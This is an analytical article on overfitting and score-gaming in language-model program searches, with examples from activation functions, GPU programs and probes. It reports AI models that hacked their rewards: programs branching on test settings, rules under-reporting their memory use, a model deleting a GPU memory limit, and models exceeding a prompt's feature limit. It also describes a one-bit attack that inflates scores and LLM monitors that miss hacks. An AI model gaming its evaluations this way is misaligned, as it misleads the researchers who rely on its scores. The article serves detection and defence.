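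The settings are therefore a fair sample for each program on the list. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of N bounded draws is likely to be from its expected value. It implies that each program has a probability of at most β/2^(k+1) of being overrated by more than r. These probabilities sum to at most β over the list, so the probability that any program on it is overrated by more than r is also at most β.

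The formula resembles the one for the winner's bias, with 2^(k+1) possible programs in place of the n candidates. Because the logarithm of 2^(k+1) is proportional to k + 1, the worst-case error grows with √k when the search can use its feedback.

Gallego works the formula for a search of ten rounds on three settings, at 95% confidence. With one bit per round,

r = B · √((11 ln 2 + ln 20)/6) ≈ 1.33B.

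The bound guarantees nothing because it exceeds the score's whole range, and a score cannot be wrong by more than that. The actual searches also showed the model the speed on each setting. At 64 bits per number, this feedback totals 1,920 bits and gives a radius of 14.9B. Reducing the radius to 0.1B would take about 530 settings with one bit of feedback per round, or about 67,000 with the full feedback.

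The radius in this example is large mostly because there are only three settings. Even a single program written before the search began would have a radius of 0.71B. Scores can still be right when the guarantee is empty, since 37 of Gallego's 53 winners passed the held-out test.

The form of the feedback determines how much information each round can reveal. *VERSE* (2026) applies the same kind of bound to a search for better software around AI agents and compares several forms of feedback. For a test of 100 tasks, the answer "improved" or "not improved" reveals one bit per round, the number of failed tasks reveals at most 6.7 bits, and a list of the tasks whose outcome changed can reveal up to 158 bits.

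### The one-bit attack

Gallego also proves that the bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor. The proof constructs an attack and assumes only that programs can recognise test cases. Specifically, the settings fall into m equally likely types, and a program can detect a setting's type and score σ above or below a neutral program on that type.

The attacker groups the types into pairs. For each pair, it submits a program that gains σ on one type and loses σ on the other, and learns only whether that program scores at least as well as the neutral one. From this single bit, the attacker infers which type is more common in the test pool. After m/2 comparisons, it writes a final program that gains σ on the more common type in every pair and loses σ on the rarer one.

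All types are equally common in the population, so the final program is as good as the neutral one. On the test pool, it scores higher than the neutral program by at least (σ/8)√(m/N) on average, provided there are at least four settings per type. With 48 settings and 12 types, six bits are enough to guarantee an average inflation of about 3 points on a 100-point scale. In Gallego's simulation, the inflation was 14 points.

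The assumption is easy to satisfy in the GPU searches, because the evaluator has to pass each program the parameters of the problem it is solving. But the attacker in the proof follows a deliberate plan. The theorem shows that one bit per round is enough to inflate a score. It does not show how often a language model looking for good programs will do so, so Gallego goes too far in calling the theory a proof that gaming is "inevitable".

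### What happens in ordinary searches

Overfitting hardly happens in some ordinary searches. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, let Claude agents develop models on eight datasets for up to several hundred rounds, with numerical scores as feedback. Scores on the reused validation data stayed close to those on held-out data throughout. In further runs, the agents saw only whether each model beat the best so far, and they did at least as well.

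The researchers' explanation is that successful strategies are simple. They compressed each strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens, which has little room for peculiarities of a test sample, and gave the prompt to a new agent that had no access to the validation data. The new agent came within 5% of the original validation result, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases.

The same agents could overfit when Bertran and colleagues let them read the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation result was then more than 10% better than the held-out result.

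Test set size probably explains much of the contrast with Hu and Tang's loops. Bertran and colleagues validated on at least 5,000 examples per dataset, so selecting the highest score rewarded luck far less than it would with 16 examples.

A program can also score well by luck when the test is inconsistent. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) studied an evolutionary search for programs to enter in machine learning competitions. Earlier agents of this kind had got worse during long runs, and other researchers attributed this to overfitting. When agents split the data and reported their own scores, performance stopped improving after a day. With one fixed, hidden test set, it kept improving for all three days, and using untouched data to choose the final program made little difference.

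They conclude that the earlier decline came from noise, such as lucky splits. That is plausible, but the new procedure also removed bugs in the agents' own scoring code, so having fewer lucky splits may explain only part of the improvement.

In all these experiments except the competitions, the held-out data came from the same source as the data used for selection. The competition search drew its own test sets from the labelled training data. The results therefore mainly show the effect of luck, and they cannot rule out proxy-only skill on a different kind of data.

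### Settings that a program cannot name

The one-bit attack fails if programs cannot recognise the settings, so an obvious defence is to make the settings unpredictable. Suppose no setting has a probability above μ, and a program can single out at most L settings and must treat all others alike. Gallego proves that the program's average inflation is then at most 2σL√(μ/N).

One of the GPU tasks illustrates the difference. Its arithmetic uses a number called the modulus, and published standards use only a handful of moduli, so a program can have a branch for each. Problem sizes, however, could be drawn from a range of about 100,000 values. With 2,048 test settings and 128 named sizes, the inflation is at most 0.018σ, compared with the 0.14σ that the attack achieved in a simulation with 128 recognisable types.

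This defence does not work against programs that respond to ranges of settings. A program can compare the problem size with the median of its range, which divides problems into two equally likely types without checking for any specific size. More cut-offs create more types. In a simulation with 25,600 equally likely settings, Gallego found that an attack using ranges inflated the score about 47 times as much as one that checked for individual settings.

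A function can also use statistics of the data, such as a batch mean, for the same purpose. Individual inputs in the lab of Vitvitskyi and colleagues are unpredictable, but the mean of 128 test inputs varies around 0.75 with a standard deviation of only 0.013. A function that receives the raw inputs can therefore recognise a test batch by checking whether the mean is above 0.5, and it will practically never be wrong. Drawing new inputs at random does not hide the difference between training and test batches, and larger batches make it clearer.

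A pointwise function can also respond differently to small and large values, because its curve can have a different shape in each range, but each output depends on only one input value.

### Why fresh data would not have saved the search

Gallego's theorems compare a score on a sample with the average over the distribution the sample came from. They therefore bound Ŝ − P but not P − T. A made-up example based on the lab's polynomials shows how much the theorems leave out.

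The lab's one-variable polynomials have coefficients between 0 and 1, so for positive inputs none bends downward and most bend upward. Suppose a network trained on inputs below 0.5 continues these curves too flatly, so its predictions above 0.5 are 0.2 too low on average. Its mean squared error there is 0.05, of which 0.2² = 0.04 comes from the flat continuation and 0.01 from other causes. Repeated measurements of this error have a standard deviation of 0.002.

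The target consists of straight lines, which the original network continues correctly. The search tries 100 variants that are no better than the original, and one that adds 0.2 to every prediction when the batch mean is above 0.5. The batch mean never exceeds 0.5 during training, so the weights cannot adapt to the added 0.2.

| Candidate | Error on the search's test sample | Error on fresh data from the same generator | Error on the target |
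|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| Luckiest of the 100 variants | 0.045 | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| Variant that reads the batch mean | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.050 |

Testing on fresh data exposes the lucky variant, but not the one that uses the batch mean. That variant keeps passing because new polynomials from the generator also bend upward and new test batches also have a mean near 0.75. With enough fresh data, Gallego's radius shrinks to almost nothing and correctly certifies an error of 0.010 on the proxy's distribution. On the target, however, this variant's error is five times the original's.

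More precise scoring can make the problem worse. In the example of 2,500 equally good candidates, proxy-only skill might also vary, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the same as the noise. If both are Gaussian and independent, the winner's score is about 9.9 points too high, half from luck and half from proxy-only skill. A test with a hundred times as many questions reduces the total to about 7 points, almost all of it from proxy-only skill. The contribution from proxy-only skill therefore rises from about 5 points to about 7, because noise now has little effect on the ranking.

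This was probably the main problem with the activation functions, since several that failed on photographs had done well on lab datasets that their own search runs never used for scoring. Turbulent's run used only the Feynman equations, yet its error was about a third of GELU's on both sets of polynomials (0.071 against 0.195, and 0.018 against 0.056). Luck probably doesn't explain a difference that large, even allowing for how the researchers picked the published functions.

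The theorems could still cover this failure if we treated whole datasets as the test settings, drawn from all the tasks on which someone might use an activation function. Each AlphaEvolve run used a single dataset, so N would be 1. Even for one function written in advance, the radius at 95% confidence would then be 1.22 times the score range. The theory would correctly give no assurance about photographs, but it could not predict which functions will fail on them. The lab datasets were also not a random draw from such tasks, since the researchers designed them all as small regression problems.

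## Signs that a discovered function will not transfer

Someone running a search can spot a function that will not transfer by comparing scores, changing the batch, checking the language model's comments and reading the code. Each method detects only some failures.

### An unselected score that lags behind

The most direct sign is a fitness proxy that keeps improving while a score not used in selection stalls or gets worse. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design *probes*, small classifiers that read a language model's internal values and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. One large run started from an existing design, the attention probe, and scored about 2,500 designs by their weighted errors on validation data. The researchers also plotted error on separate test data.

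The run closed roughly half of the gap in test error between the attention probe and a perfect one, but the designs improved less on test data than the search curve suggested. Kramár and colleagues attribute a large early gain partly to luck, because some random initialisations happened to suit their weighting of the errors. Their evaluator trained each design from several initialisations to reduce this noise.

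Two of the designs were later retrained on a different mix of data, and the errors were weighted differently. Under the new weighting, test error was 3.53% for the attention probe, 2.87% for a design from early in the run and 2.53% for the final design.

These averages improved with both designs, even though the probe got much worse at catching known jailbreaks, which are attacks reworded to get past safeguards. The search scored designs on attacks hidden in very long prompts but not on jailbreaks. The share of long-prompt attacks that the probe missed fell from 87.9% to 7.8% with the early design and 4.8% with the final one. The share of jailbreaks missed rose from 2.4% to 42.3% with the early design, then fell to 11.3% with the final one. A searcher therefore needs to separately track scores that were not used for selection.

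Tracking can also show when overfitting began. Gallego retested each successive best program from three of the GPU program searches on the held-out setting. The search and held-out scores moved together until a program specialised for the visible settings became the best. After that, the search score kept rising, but on the held-out setting the programs either ran slower than the starting program or gave wrong answers. With such a record, a researcher can compare the programs from just before and just after the scores diverged.

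A single low held-out score is weak evidence that a function will not transfer. *EliteTable* (2026), a study of searches for programs that control simulated machines, saved the winner of every generation and scored them on held-out episodes only after the search. Held-out performance sometimes dipped partway through the search. On one task, Acrobot, the median change in held-out performance was negative.

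When a change raises both the selected score and the score on new data, the sizes of the two gains can be more informative than their direction. In *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026), language models wrote signal-processing programs with or without access to the evaluator's code. Access raised the selected score by 0.093 on average, but the score on new kinds of signal and noise by only 0.009. One of the three search methods gained 0.066 on the new signals, and the other two each lost 0.020.

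The searcher can check how much of a lag is due to chance by retraining the candidate from new starting weights and rescoring it on fresh data from the same generator.

This sign is useful only if the searcher watches the right unselected score. In the search by Vitvitskyi and colleagues, occasional training runs on CIFAR-10 would have exposed both Symmetric Phase-Flipped and FISG, but scores on the other synthetic datasets and CLRS-30 would not have exposed either.

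The score also must not be used for selection. *Autonomous Discovery of Wireless Communications Algorithms* (2026) proposes a validation tool that would only detect when algorithms start to overfit, so that the search stops refining them. But dropping candidates based on the tool's results is a form of selection, and over many generations the search could fit the tool as well. Scoring saved winners after the run, as *EliteTable* does, avoids this problem but cannot stop a bad run early.

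### Outputs that change with the rest of the batch

A *companion-swap test* checks for batch dependence by holding one example fixed and replacing, reordering and removing the others:

```
def companion_swap(f, x, others, replacements):
    base = f([x] + others)[0]

    for new in replacements:                     # replace
        record_difference(base, f([x] + new)[0])

    record_difference(base, f(shuffle(others) + [x])[-1])   # reorder

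    for k in (0, 1, 7, 31, 63):                  # remove
        record_difference(base, f([x] + others[:k])[0])
```

A function is batch-dependent if its output for a fixed input changes by much more than rounding error when the rest of the batch is replaced. The replacements should include a new draw from the same source, a draw from a shifted range, and a batch with one extreme value, because a function that uses the largest value in the batch may react only to the extreme value.

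Turbulent passes the reordering step because a mean and a standard deviation do not depend on order, but it fails the replacement step when the new examples come from a different range. The reordering step detects functions that compare each example with its neighbour in the batch, and the removal step detects functions that use the number of examples.

A function can make one example's output depend on another example's input even when the software computes a derivative of zero for that output with respect to that input, so checking the derivative cannot replace the swap. FISG passes one of its measurements through `stop_gradient`, an instruction that makes the software treat a quantity as constant when it computes derivatives. A function that did this to a batch mean would pass the derivative test and still fail the swap.

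The swap shows that a dependence exists, but not how much it matters. To measure this, the searcher can compare a trained network's accuracy on the same test examples in batches of 1, 8, 32, 128 and 512. Any batch normalisation should use its stored averages, or it will also affect the comparison. If accuracy falls in small batches, the network probably relies on batch statistics that are hard to estimate from a few examples. The searcher should repeat the sweep with sorted and mixed batches, because even a large batch can give misleading statistics.

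A flat curve doesn't rule out poor transfer. On photographs, Turbulent's two statistics may barely change between ordinary batches, so the sweep might show almost no effect even though the function transfers badly.

A pointwise function such as Quaternion-Inspired doesn't use the other examples in the batch, so it will always pass the swap test. It will also pass the sweep if the rest of the network processes each example independently. If the search has overfitted such a function, the fault is in the shape of its curve, which is the same in every batch.

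FISG and Symmetric Phase-Flipped would also pass, so the test would catch only Turbulent among the printed functions that did badly on images.

The searcher can run a similar test on features by shuffling the features of an example, applying the function, and restoring the original order. If this changes the result in a fully connected layer, the function relies on the order of the features, which is arbitrary there. FISG and Symmetric Phase-Flipped both fail. Quaternion-Inspired and GMTU also pass this test, so showing that they will not transfer requires a different network or dataset.

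### Comments that do not match the code

Vitvitskyi and colleagues concede that the language model's explanations of its functions can be "questionable" but value them as hypotheses that researchers can test. Simple arithmetic is enough to test some of them.

According to its comments, Symmetric Phase-Flipped silences inputs far outside the familiar range. To do so, the code multiplies the input x by

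g(x) = exp(−(|x|/20)⁴).

This factor is about 0.9999 at x = 2 and still 0.94 at x = 10. The researchers did not report the range of inputs that this function received in the lab. If the range was about −2 to 2, as for the three functions they examined, the silencing factor stayed very close to 1 and contributed nothing to the function's score.

The function also adds a wave to the input. With u = x/5, the height of the wave is the absolute value of

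h(x) = 2u · e^(−u/2) · (1 + 2u · e^(−u/1.5)).

The comments describe this wave as close to zero for familiar inputs and as fading away for distant ones. The formula gives something else.

| Input x | Silencing factor g(x) | Height of the wave |
|---|---|---|
| −40 | 0.0000001 | 2.9 million, before a final step limits the output |
| −2 | 0.9999 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.9999 | 1.06 |
| 40 | 0.0000001 | 0.32 |

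At x = 2 the wave is more than half as large as the input, so the part described as dormant may well have produced much of the lab score. The code also omits an absolute value in u, which makes the wave grow very large for large negative inputs. A final step keeps the output between −10 and 10, so at inputs around −40 the function jumps between those limits when it should be near zero.

To test whether a part of a function matters, the searcher can replace it with a constant, here g = 1, and score the function again. If the lab score stays the same, the search did not select for that part. The searcher should also record the range of the function's inputs in both the lab and the target network, because larger inputs in the target network could activate a part that had no effect in the lab.

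The comments in the printed code often do not match what the code does. FISG's comments describe mixing the input with a smoothed version to damp its high frequencies, but the code only reverses the phases of those frequencies, which leaves their strength unchanged. Each program is an edit of an earlier one, so the description may be left over from a previous version. GMTU's comments describe "a series of decaying echoes", but the code contains none.

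A mismatch between a function's comments and its code does not predict failure. The comments on GELU-Sinc, the researchers' favourite, wrongly describe its ripples as confined to a region around zero. Turbulent transferred badly even though its comments accurately describe how it uses the batch. A mismatch is therefore most useful for deciding which part of the code to test.

Strange ideas in the comments are no better at predicting whether a function will transfer. Late in the search for probes, phrases like "Holographic Attention" began to appear in the best programs. Kramár and colleagues think this probably came from one of their prompts, in which they asked for a crazy idea and added "Make it crazy with a capital C". The final design was more complicated than the early one but had a lower test error. In the search for activation functions, the model used the word "crazy" in its comments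 on both FISG and GELU-Sinc.

In *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard*, Brown, He and colleagues (2025) tried to automate the comparison between comments and code while searching for programs that pair the members of two sets one to one. A language model graded each program from 0 to 1 on whether it implemented the algorithm in its own description, and also checked for cheating and judged simplicity. When the same model graded the same program repeatedly, the scores covered the whole range.

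Brown and colleagues recommend using such models to filter out cheating programs rather than to score programs. Their instructions stopped one kind of cheating, in which a program listed all members of both sets and matched them by position. In another search, though, a program that hunted for a suitable partner for each item got a nearly perfect score. The researchers conclude that an expert still has to inspect the top programs occasionally.

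### Searching and reading the code

The quickest check of the code itself is a text search for branches that test the values of the evaluation settings. Gallego recommends this search and reports that it flags every winner that gamed the score through an explicit condition. It does not flag the multiplication routine that ran at about a third of the starting program's speed on the held-out setting, because that program contains no new branch. It also does not reveal a wrong constant or a method that suits only evenly spread data.

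The search can also flag good programs. Opus wrote separate code for each announced width of one hash function but tuned all the versions equally, and its program still ran slightly faster on the held-out width. A match is therefore a reason to read the program before rejecting it.

Activation functions need different search terms. None of the eight printed functions contains an `if` statement, so a search for explicit branches would find nothing. A search for `mean`, `std`, `fft` and `roll` would find Turbulent, FISG and Symmetric Phase-Flipped, but not Quaternion-Inspired or GMTU, whose code uses only pointwise arithmetic.

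Language models can read for meaning as well as for particular words. To grade the GPU programs, Gallego gave a language model the full record of each search and required it to cite a specific piece of code, or measurements showing that the hardware was at its limit. A second model graded 21 cases without seeing the first's grades. The two agreed on 15, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). On the simpler question of whether a program had gamed the test or was benign, they agreed on 18.

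Most disagreements were about borderline cases, such as whether a program without an explicit branch can count as a fingerprint or whether a small slowdown is noise. The second grading also exposed one mistaken grade, which was corrected.

These figures measure how consistently the two grader models explain a failure, not how well either could predict one, because both received the held-out speeds. Nearly all of the 21 programs had failed the held-out test or contained a branch for a disclosed setting, so the comparison can't show how often the graders would wrongly flag ordinary winners.

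Agreement between models can also hide shared mistakes. In *BAITBENCH*, two models judged whether AI agents had exploited planted shortcuts, and agreed on 93.6% of runs, with a kappa of 0.872. On tasks whose data contained no real signal, kappa was 0.52, because the judges had different thresholds for noise. People labelled a small set of mostly difficult cases. The two models agreed with each other on 23 of these, and their shared answer matched the human label in 18.

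*EvilGenie* (2025) tested how well model judges detect cheating in solutions to programming contest problems. On the unambiguous problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no cheating that the researchers know of. They expect detection to be harder in larger code bases with more complex goals.

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) reviewed missed cases and found that models often dismissed a hack as poor engineering, or accepted it because the user in the transcript had accepted it. Successful detections usually quoted the offending code, which supports the requirement Gallego imposed on the graders.

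Reading the code can still reveal problems that tests miss. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) had two models read GPU programs that had already beaten a corrected speed baseline and passed hidden tests on four kinds of input. The audit turned up six confirmed hacks.

All these checks came after the programs had been written and selected. Vesper, the search system in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, checks the code during the search. After the evaluator scores a candidate, a second agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Vesper bars flagged candidates from becoming parents, so later programs cannot inherit their exploits.

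The researchers tried this on a standard packing problem, which is to fit 26 circles inside a square without overlap so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The second agent, running the inexpensive model gpt-5.1-codex-mini, flagged 7.8% of the programs written by the stronger gpt-5.2-codex in one set-up and 16.6% in another, where the programming agent could consult a database of earlier attempts. It flagged none of the programs that gpt-5.1-codex-mini wrote.

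The paper reports no false-alarm or miss rates for this check, so its accuracy is unknown. There is some indirect evidence that the check blocks blatant hacks. Without it, the highest scores from gpt-5.2-codex exceeded ten billion on a problem where the best genuine score was about 2.636, while with it, no recorded score was higher than that genuine best. But a hack with a believable score could have passed the check, and some of the flagged programs may have been sound.

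It is also unclear whether the check helped the search. The paper concludes that it helped gpt-5.2-codex. But without the database, the best score was 2.63599 whether the check was on or off, once the researchers had discarded every score above 3. With the database, it was slightly lower with the check on. On this problem, a simple upper limit on the score did about as well as the check.

Even an accurate version of this check would probably not flag Turbulent, because the second agent looks for programs that exploit the scorer, and Turbulent does not exploit it.

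## Limiting what a candidate can read and how complex it can be

A searcher can also try to keep overfitted functions from winning by withholding the information candidates need to compute batch statistics, or by penalising complicated candidates. People often recommend the two together, but they exclude different functions. A ban on batch statistics would have removed Turbulent, which is short and uses the whole batch, but not Phase-Locked, which is very long and uses one number at a time. A limit on length would have removed only Phase-Locked.

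### One number at a time

Vitvitskyi and colleagues gave each candidate the whole tensor. In JAX, the Python library that their printed code uses, the evaluator needs only one different line to restrict a candidate to single numbers:

```
# Whole tensor: the candidate can combine any entries
y = candidate(x)

# One number: JAX applies the candidate to each entry separately
y = jax.vmap(candidate)(x.reshape(-1)).reshape(x.shape)
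```

The second version lays the tensor out as one long list, applies the candidate to each item, and restores the original shape. The candidate may still call `mean`, but the mean of a single number is the number itself. Turbulent would run with m = x and z = 0 everywhere, which turns it into the pointwise curve

sign(x) · log(1 + 0.5|x|) + 0.2 · sin(2x).

FISG and Symmetric Phase-Flipped would stop with an error, because both work along the last axis of an array and a single number has no axes. Python programs can also pass information in other ways, such as through global variables, so the companion-swap test is still worth running on the restricted function.

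The restriction also excludes useful functions, including batch normalisation, layer normalisation (which rescales an example using the mean and standard deviation of its own features) and softmax (which turns a list of scores into probabilities). A looser version, `jax.vmap(candidate)(x)`, passes the candidate one whole example at a time. It permits layer normalisation and softmax but still hides the other examples. It would also have allowed FISG and Symmetric Phase-Flipped.

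### EvoNorm, with and without the batch

An older study comes close to the comparison missing from the AlphaEvolve search. In *Evolving Normalization-Activation Layers*, Liu, Brock and colleagues (2020) searched for a single layer to replace both the normalisation and the activation function in image networks, and called the results EvoNorms. Their search used random mutations instead of a language model, and each candidate was a graph of at most 14 nodes. Four nodes were fixed inputs, and each of the others applied one operation from a short list of arithmetic, a few standard curves, and statistics such as a mean or standard deviation over a chosen set of axes.

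One of those sets of axes included the batch. A search with the full list produced the B series. For the S series, they ran another search without the batch operations. Statistics within a single image stayed on the list, so an S layer is not pointwise, but it does process each image independently. Leaving out a final trainable scale and shift, the leading layer of each series is

B0(x) = x / max(s_batch, v·x + s_image)

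S0(x) = x · sigmoid(v·x) / s_group

where v is trainable, s_batch is the standard deviation of a channel across the batch, s_image is the same quantity within one image, and s_group covers a group of channels within one image. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, in percent, for two networks with 128 or 4 images per processor.

| Layer | Uses the batch | ResNet-50, 128 | ResNet-50, 4 | MobileNetV2, 128 | MobileNetV2, 4 |
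|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation + ReLU | Yes | 76.3 | 70.9 | 73.4 | 66.7 |
| EvoNorm-B0 | Yes | 76.6 | not reported | 75.0 | not reported |
| Group normalisation + ReLU | No | 75.3 | 75.8 | 72.2 | 72.4 |
| EvoNorm-S0 | No | 76.1 | 76.5 | 73.9 | 74.0 |

With large batches, S0 was 0.5 points less accurate than B0 on ResNet-50 and 1.1 points less accurate on MobileNetV2. Longer training on augmented images reduced the ResNet-50 gap to 0.1 points. With four images per processor, S0 lost no accuracy, while batch normalisation lost 5.4 and 6.7 points on the two networks. B0 would probably lose some accuracy too, since it divides by a batch statistic, but there are no small-batch ImageNet results for it. The two searches also trained each candidate for different lengths of time (2,000 steps for B, 5,000 for S), so the gaps between S0 and B0 do not isolate the effect of the ban.

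B0's ability to transfer seems more important here. The search trained its candidates on CIFAR-10, and B0 then did well on ImageNet and in object detection. In one standard detector, average precision was 42.1 with batch normalisation, 44.0 with B0 and 43.6 with S0. So access to the batch does not by itself lead a search to functions that fail elsewhere.

Several differences from the AlphaEvolve search could explain this. B0 switches to stored averages after training, as batch normalisation does, so it gets no information from a test batch. The proxy used real images, and every candidate had to work in three different networks. Liu and colleagues added that requirement after trying 5,000 random layers in three networks and finding that some trained well in one but did no better than guessing in another. They also re-ranked the ten best candidates on held-out ImageNet images.

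The final layers still performed well in networks that the search had not used. In MnasNet, B0 reached 75.3% against 74.6% for batch normalisation with ReLU, and in the much larger EfficientNet-B5 the two tied at 83.6%. In an image generator, both EvoNorms beat batch normalisation on one measure of image quality but did worse on another.

Researchers can't simply delete the batch statistic from a finished function. When Liu and colleagues removed s_batch from B0, ResNet-50 failed to train in all three attempts. So a ban on batch statistics has to apply during the search, when candidates can still adapt to it.

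### Values that the host sets

The *host*, the program that runs a candidate, can also control the evaluation settings. In *Progress over Points*, Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025) used an evolutionary search to speed up the training of a small language model to a fixed error on held-out text. The model that wrote the candidates could edit any part of the training program, including the parts that define the test.

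The host therefore sets the training data, the validation data and the length of the validation texts each time it runs a candidate, overriding whatever the candidate's code specifies. It also supplies its own loss function (the formula for the error) and the masks that stop the model from reading later words or other documents.

The best program found under these rules still beat the existing record, finishing training in 172.7 seconds rather than 175.2. However, keeping the loss function fixed also blocks legitimate improvements to it. Jin and colleagues accept this limitation and suggest that a future version could check whether a new loss function is equivalent to the old one. They do not report a search without the protections, so the number of exploits the rules prevented is unknown.

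The host should measure some quantities itself. *Vulcan* (2025) describes a search for cache-management rules in which each rule had to report its memory use per stored object. All fifty rules under-reported it and exceeded their memory budget. The evaluator scored them as 3% to 5.1% better than a simple first-in, first-out rule.

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, tested three search systems on ten computer systems problems and found more reward hacking when the language model could rewrite a whole file. In one task, the model deleted the variable that held the GPU memory limit, and the new program caught the resulting error and continued without a limit. The researchers recommend starting with edits to marked passages only, which prevents the model from changing such variables.

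All these measures stop a candidate from changing the test, but it can still fit the test without changing any settings, and Turbulent changes none. The host could also control the batch statistics. An evaluator could store m and s during training, then measure the OOD error by calling `candidate(x, m, s)` on one number at a time with the stored values. A function could still normalise its inputs, but it could no longer use the test batch to work out how far they had shifted. This would keep much of what is useful about normalisation and remove the information that probably helped Turbulent, though nobody has tried it in the activation-function lab.

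### Rewarding simplicity

The usual way to favour simple candidates is to subtract a penalty from the score:

J(c) = F(c) − λ · C(c)

Here F is the fitness proxy, C measures the complexity of candidate c, and λ is how much each extra unit of complexity must raise the score to be worth adding. With λ = 0, the search ignores complexity.

In genetic programming, penalizing complexity is called *parsimony pressure*. It is mainly used to control *bloat*, the growth of programs without a matching gain in fitness. Code that doesn't affect the score tends to accumulate unless it is penalized. The silencing factor in Symmetric Phase-Flipped may be an example. The problem is an old one, and *EvoSpeak* (2025), which combines genetic programming with language models, cites a comparison of methods for controlling bloat.

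Vitvitskyi and colleagues did not test a simplicity penalty, but their published results allow a rough calculation of which of their functions a penalty would have chosen. In the table, F is the negative of the lab error, in thousandths, and C is the number of operations in the printed code, counting each arithmetic step or library call as one.

| Function | Operations | Lab error | J at λ = 2 | J at λ = 6 | ImageNet accuracy |
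|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 1 | 78.8 | −80.8 | −84.8 | 74.5% |
| GELUSine | 4 | 54.7 | −62.7 | **−78.7** | 74.5% |
| GELU-Sinc | 5 | 68.7 | −78.7 | −98.7 | 73.9% |
| GMTU | 9 | 51.9 | −69.9 | −105.9 | 67.6% |
| FISG | 15 | 3.3 | **−33.3** | −93.3 | 16.7% |
| Turbulent | 18 | 29.8 | −65.8 | −137.8 | 61.0% |
| Symmetric Phase-Flipped | about 84 | 2.0 | −170 | −506 | 0.1% |

A small penalty replaces Symmetric Phase-Flipped with FISG, which is little improvement. FISG ranks first until λ reaches about 4.7, followed by GELUSine up to about 8 and GELU beyond that. Quaternion-Inspired and Phase-Locked have more operations and a higher error than FISG, so no value of λ would select them. A searcher could not tell from the lab scores that a λ of 6 is a better choice than 2, and would need evidence from outside the lab to set it.

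The one-number interface makes the outcome much less sensitive to the choice of λ. It excludes FISG, Turbulent and Symmetric Phase-Flipped, and GELUSine then ranks first for any λ between about 0.6 and 8. This only re-ranks functions from searches without a penalty, and a search with one would have produced other candidates, but it suggests that the two restrictions may work better together than the penalty does alone.

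Instead of fixing λ, a searcher can keep the best candidate at each level of complexity. The result is a *Pareto frontier*, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on one measure without being worse on the other. In the table, the frontier consists of GELU, GELUSine, GMTU, FISG and Symmetric Phase-Flipped. A searcher using a fixed λ would not select GMTU at any value. GELU-Sinc, the researchers' favourite, is not on the frontier because GELUSine is both shorter and more accurate in the lab.

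Pareto frontiers are common in symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a set of data. *Iterated Agent for Symbolic Regression* (2025) describes a language-model search that ends by plotting each formula's fit against its size, so that experts can choose among the formulas. This only postpones the decision about λ, but the experts can use knowledge that the score doesn't include.

### What the complexity measures miss

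Program length is the easiest measure to compute, but it changes with comments and formatting and doesn't reflect how much work a library function does. Counting operations avoids the first problem but still treats a library call as a single step. FISG looks fairly simple in the table because each of its Fourier transforms counts as one operation.

A count of computation includes the work done inside library calls and on each pass through a loop. Phase-Locked has about 110 operations in its code, but most are in a loop that runs ten times, so the function performs nearly 800 for each number it processes. By this measure Phase-Locked is much more complex than Symmetric Phase-Flipped, although the two have fairly similar numbers of operations in their code.

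Vitvitskyi and colleagues capped the computation used in training, but elaborate functions still passed because most of that computation is in the network's layers of weights. In the lab's network, computing one input to the activation function usually takes 64 multiplications and about as many additions. Symmetric Phase-Flipped adds fewer operations than that, about 84, so this kind of cap leaves plenty of room for complicated formulas.

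None of these measures prevents candidates from exploiting batch statistics, because computing a batch mean takes only one short call, one operation, and roughly one addition per number. Researchers could penalize operations that combine examples more heavily, but banning them is simpler.

### Complexity limits in searches with language models

Few studies directly test complexity penalties in this kind of search. *LLM-Meta-SR* (2025) reports one such test, in a search for parent-selection rules for symbolic regression. With bloat control, the best candidates' code stayed at around 50 lines instead of continuing to grow, and the search score improved faster. This is good evidence that a penalty can help the search, but it does not show that the resulting rules transfer better.

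Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, used AlphaEvolve to find programs that predict how people and language models play repeated rock-paper-scissors. They adapted an earlier method built on FunSearch and added simplicity as a second objective, partly to avoid overfitting. They measured simplicity by Halstead effort, which estimates how hard a program is to understand from its total and distinct operators and operands. They did not use the Bayesian information criterion, a standard statistical penalty, because it depends on the number of data points and fitted parameters, which were the same for all their programs.

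Many programs on Wang and colleagues' frontier predicted moves about equally well despite large differences in complexity, so the researchers could choose a simpler one with almost no loss of accuracy. For their analysis, they took the simplest program whose evaluation score was within 0.005 of the best, on a scale where random guessing scores 1/3. They report no search without the simplicity objective, so it is unclear whether that objective reduced overfitting.

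A third study gives evidence against limiting complexity. In *Evolutionary Search for Automated Design of Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, Seleznyov, Korbut and colleagues (2026) evolved programs that estimate how unsure a language model is about a claim, to help flag false ones. Their prompt included the instruction "Use up to 3 features", meaning three quantities computed from the model's internal values. The open model gpt-oss-120b kept to this limit. Anthropic's Claude models exceeded it, using between 10 and 30 features, and their programs generalised better across nine test datasets, only one of which had been used to score candidates during the search.

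Seleznyov and colleagues also compared program length with test performance for six language models. Longer programs did consistently better for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, but not for the other four. Other complexity measures gave similar results.

The comparison between Claude and gpt-oss-120b is confounded, because the models that wrote the longer programs may also be better at the task. The advantage also did not extend far. On a second task, which included translation and summarisation, the five Claude programs tested averaged between 53.7 and 54.5, while the simple method that most of the searches started from scored 54.4. The study does show fairly clearly that a model may not obey a limit stated in its prompt, so the evaluator has to enforce it.

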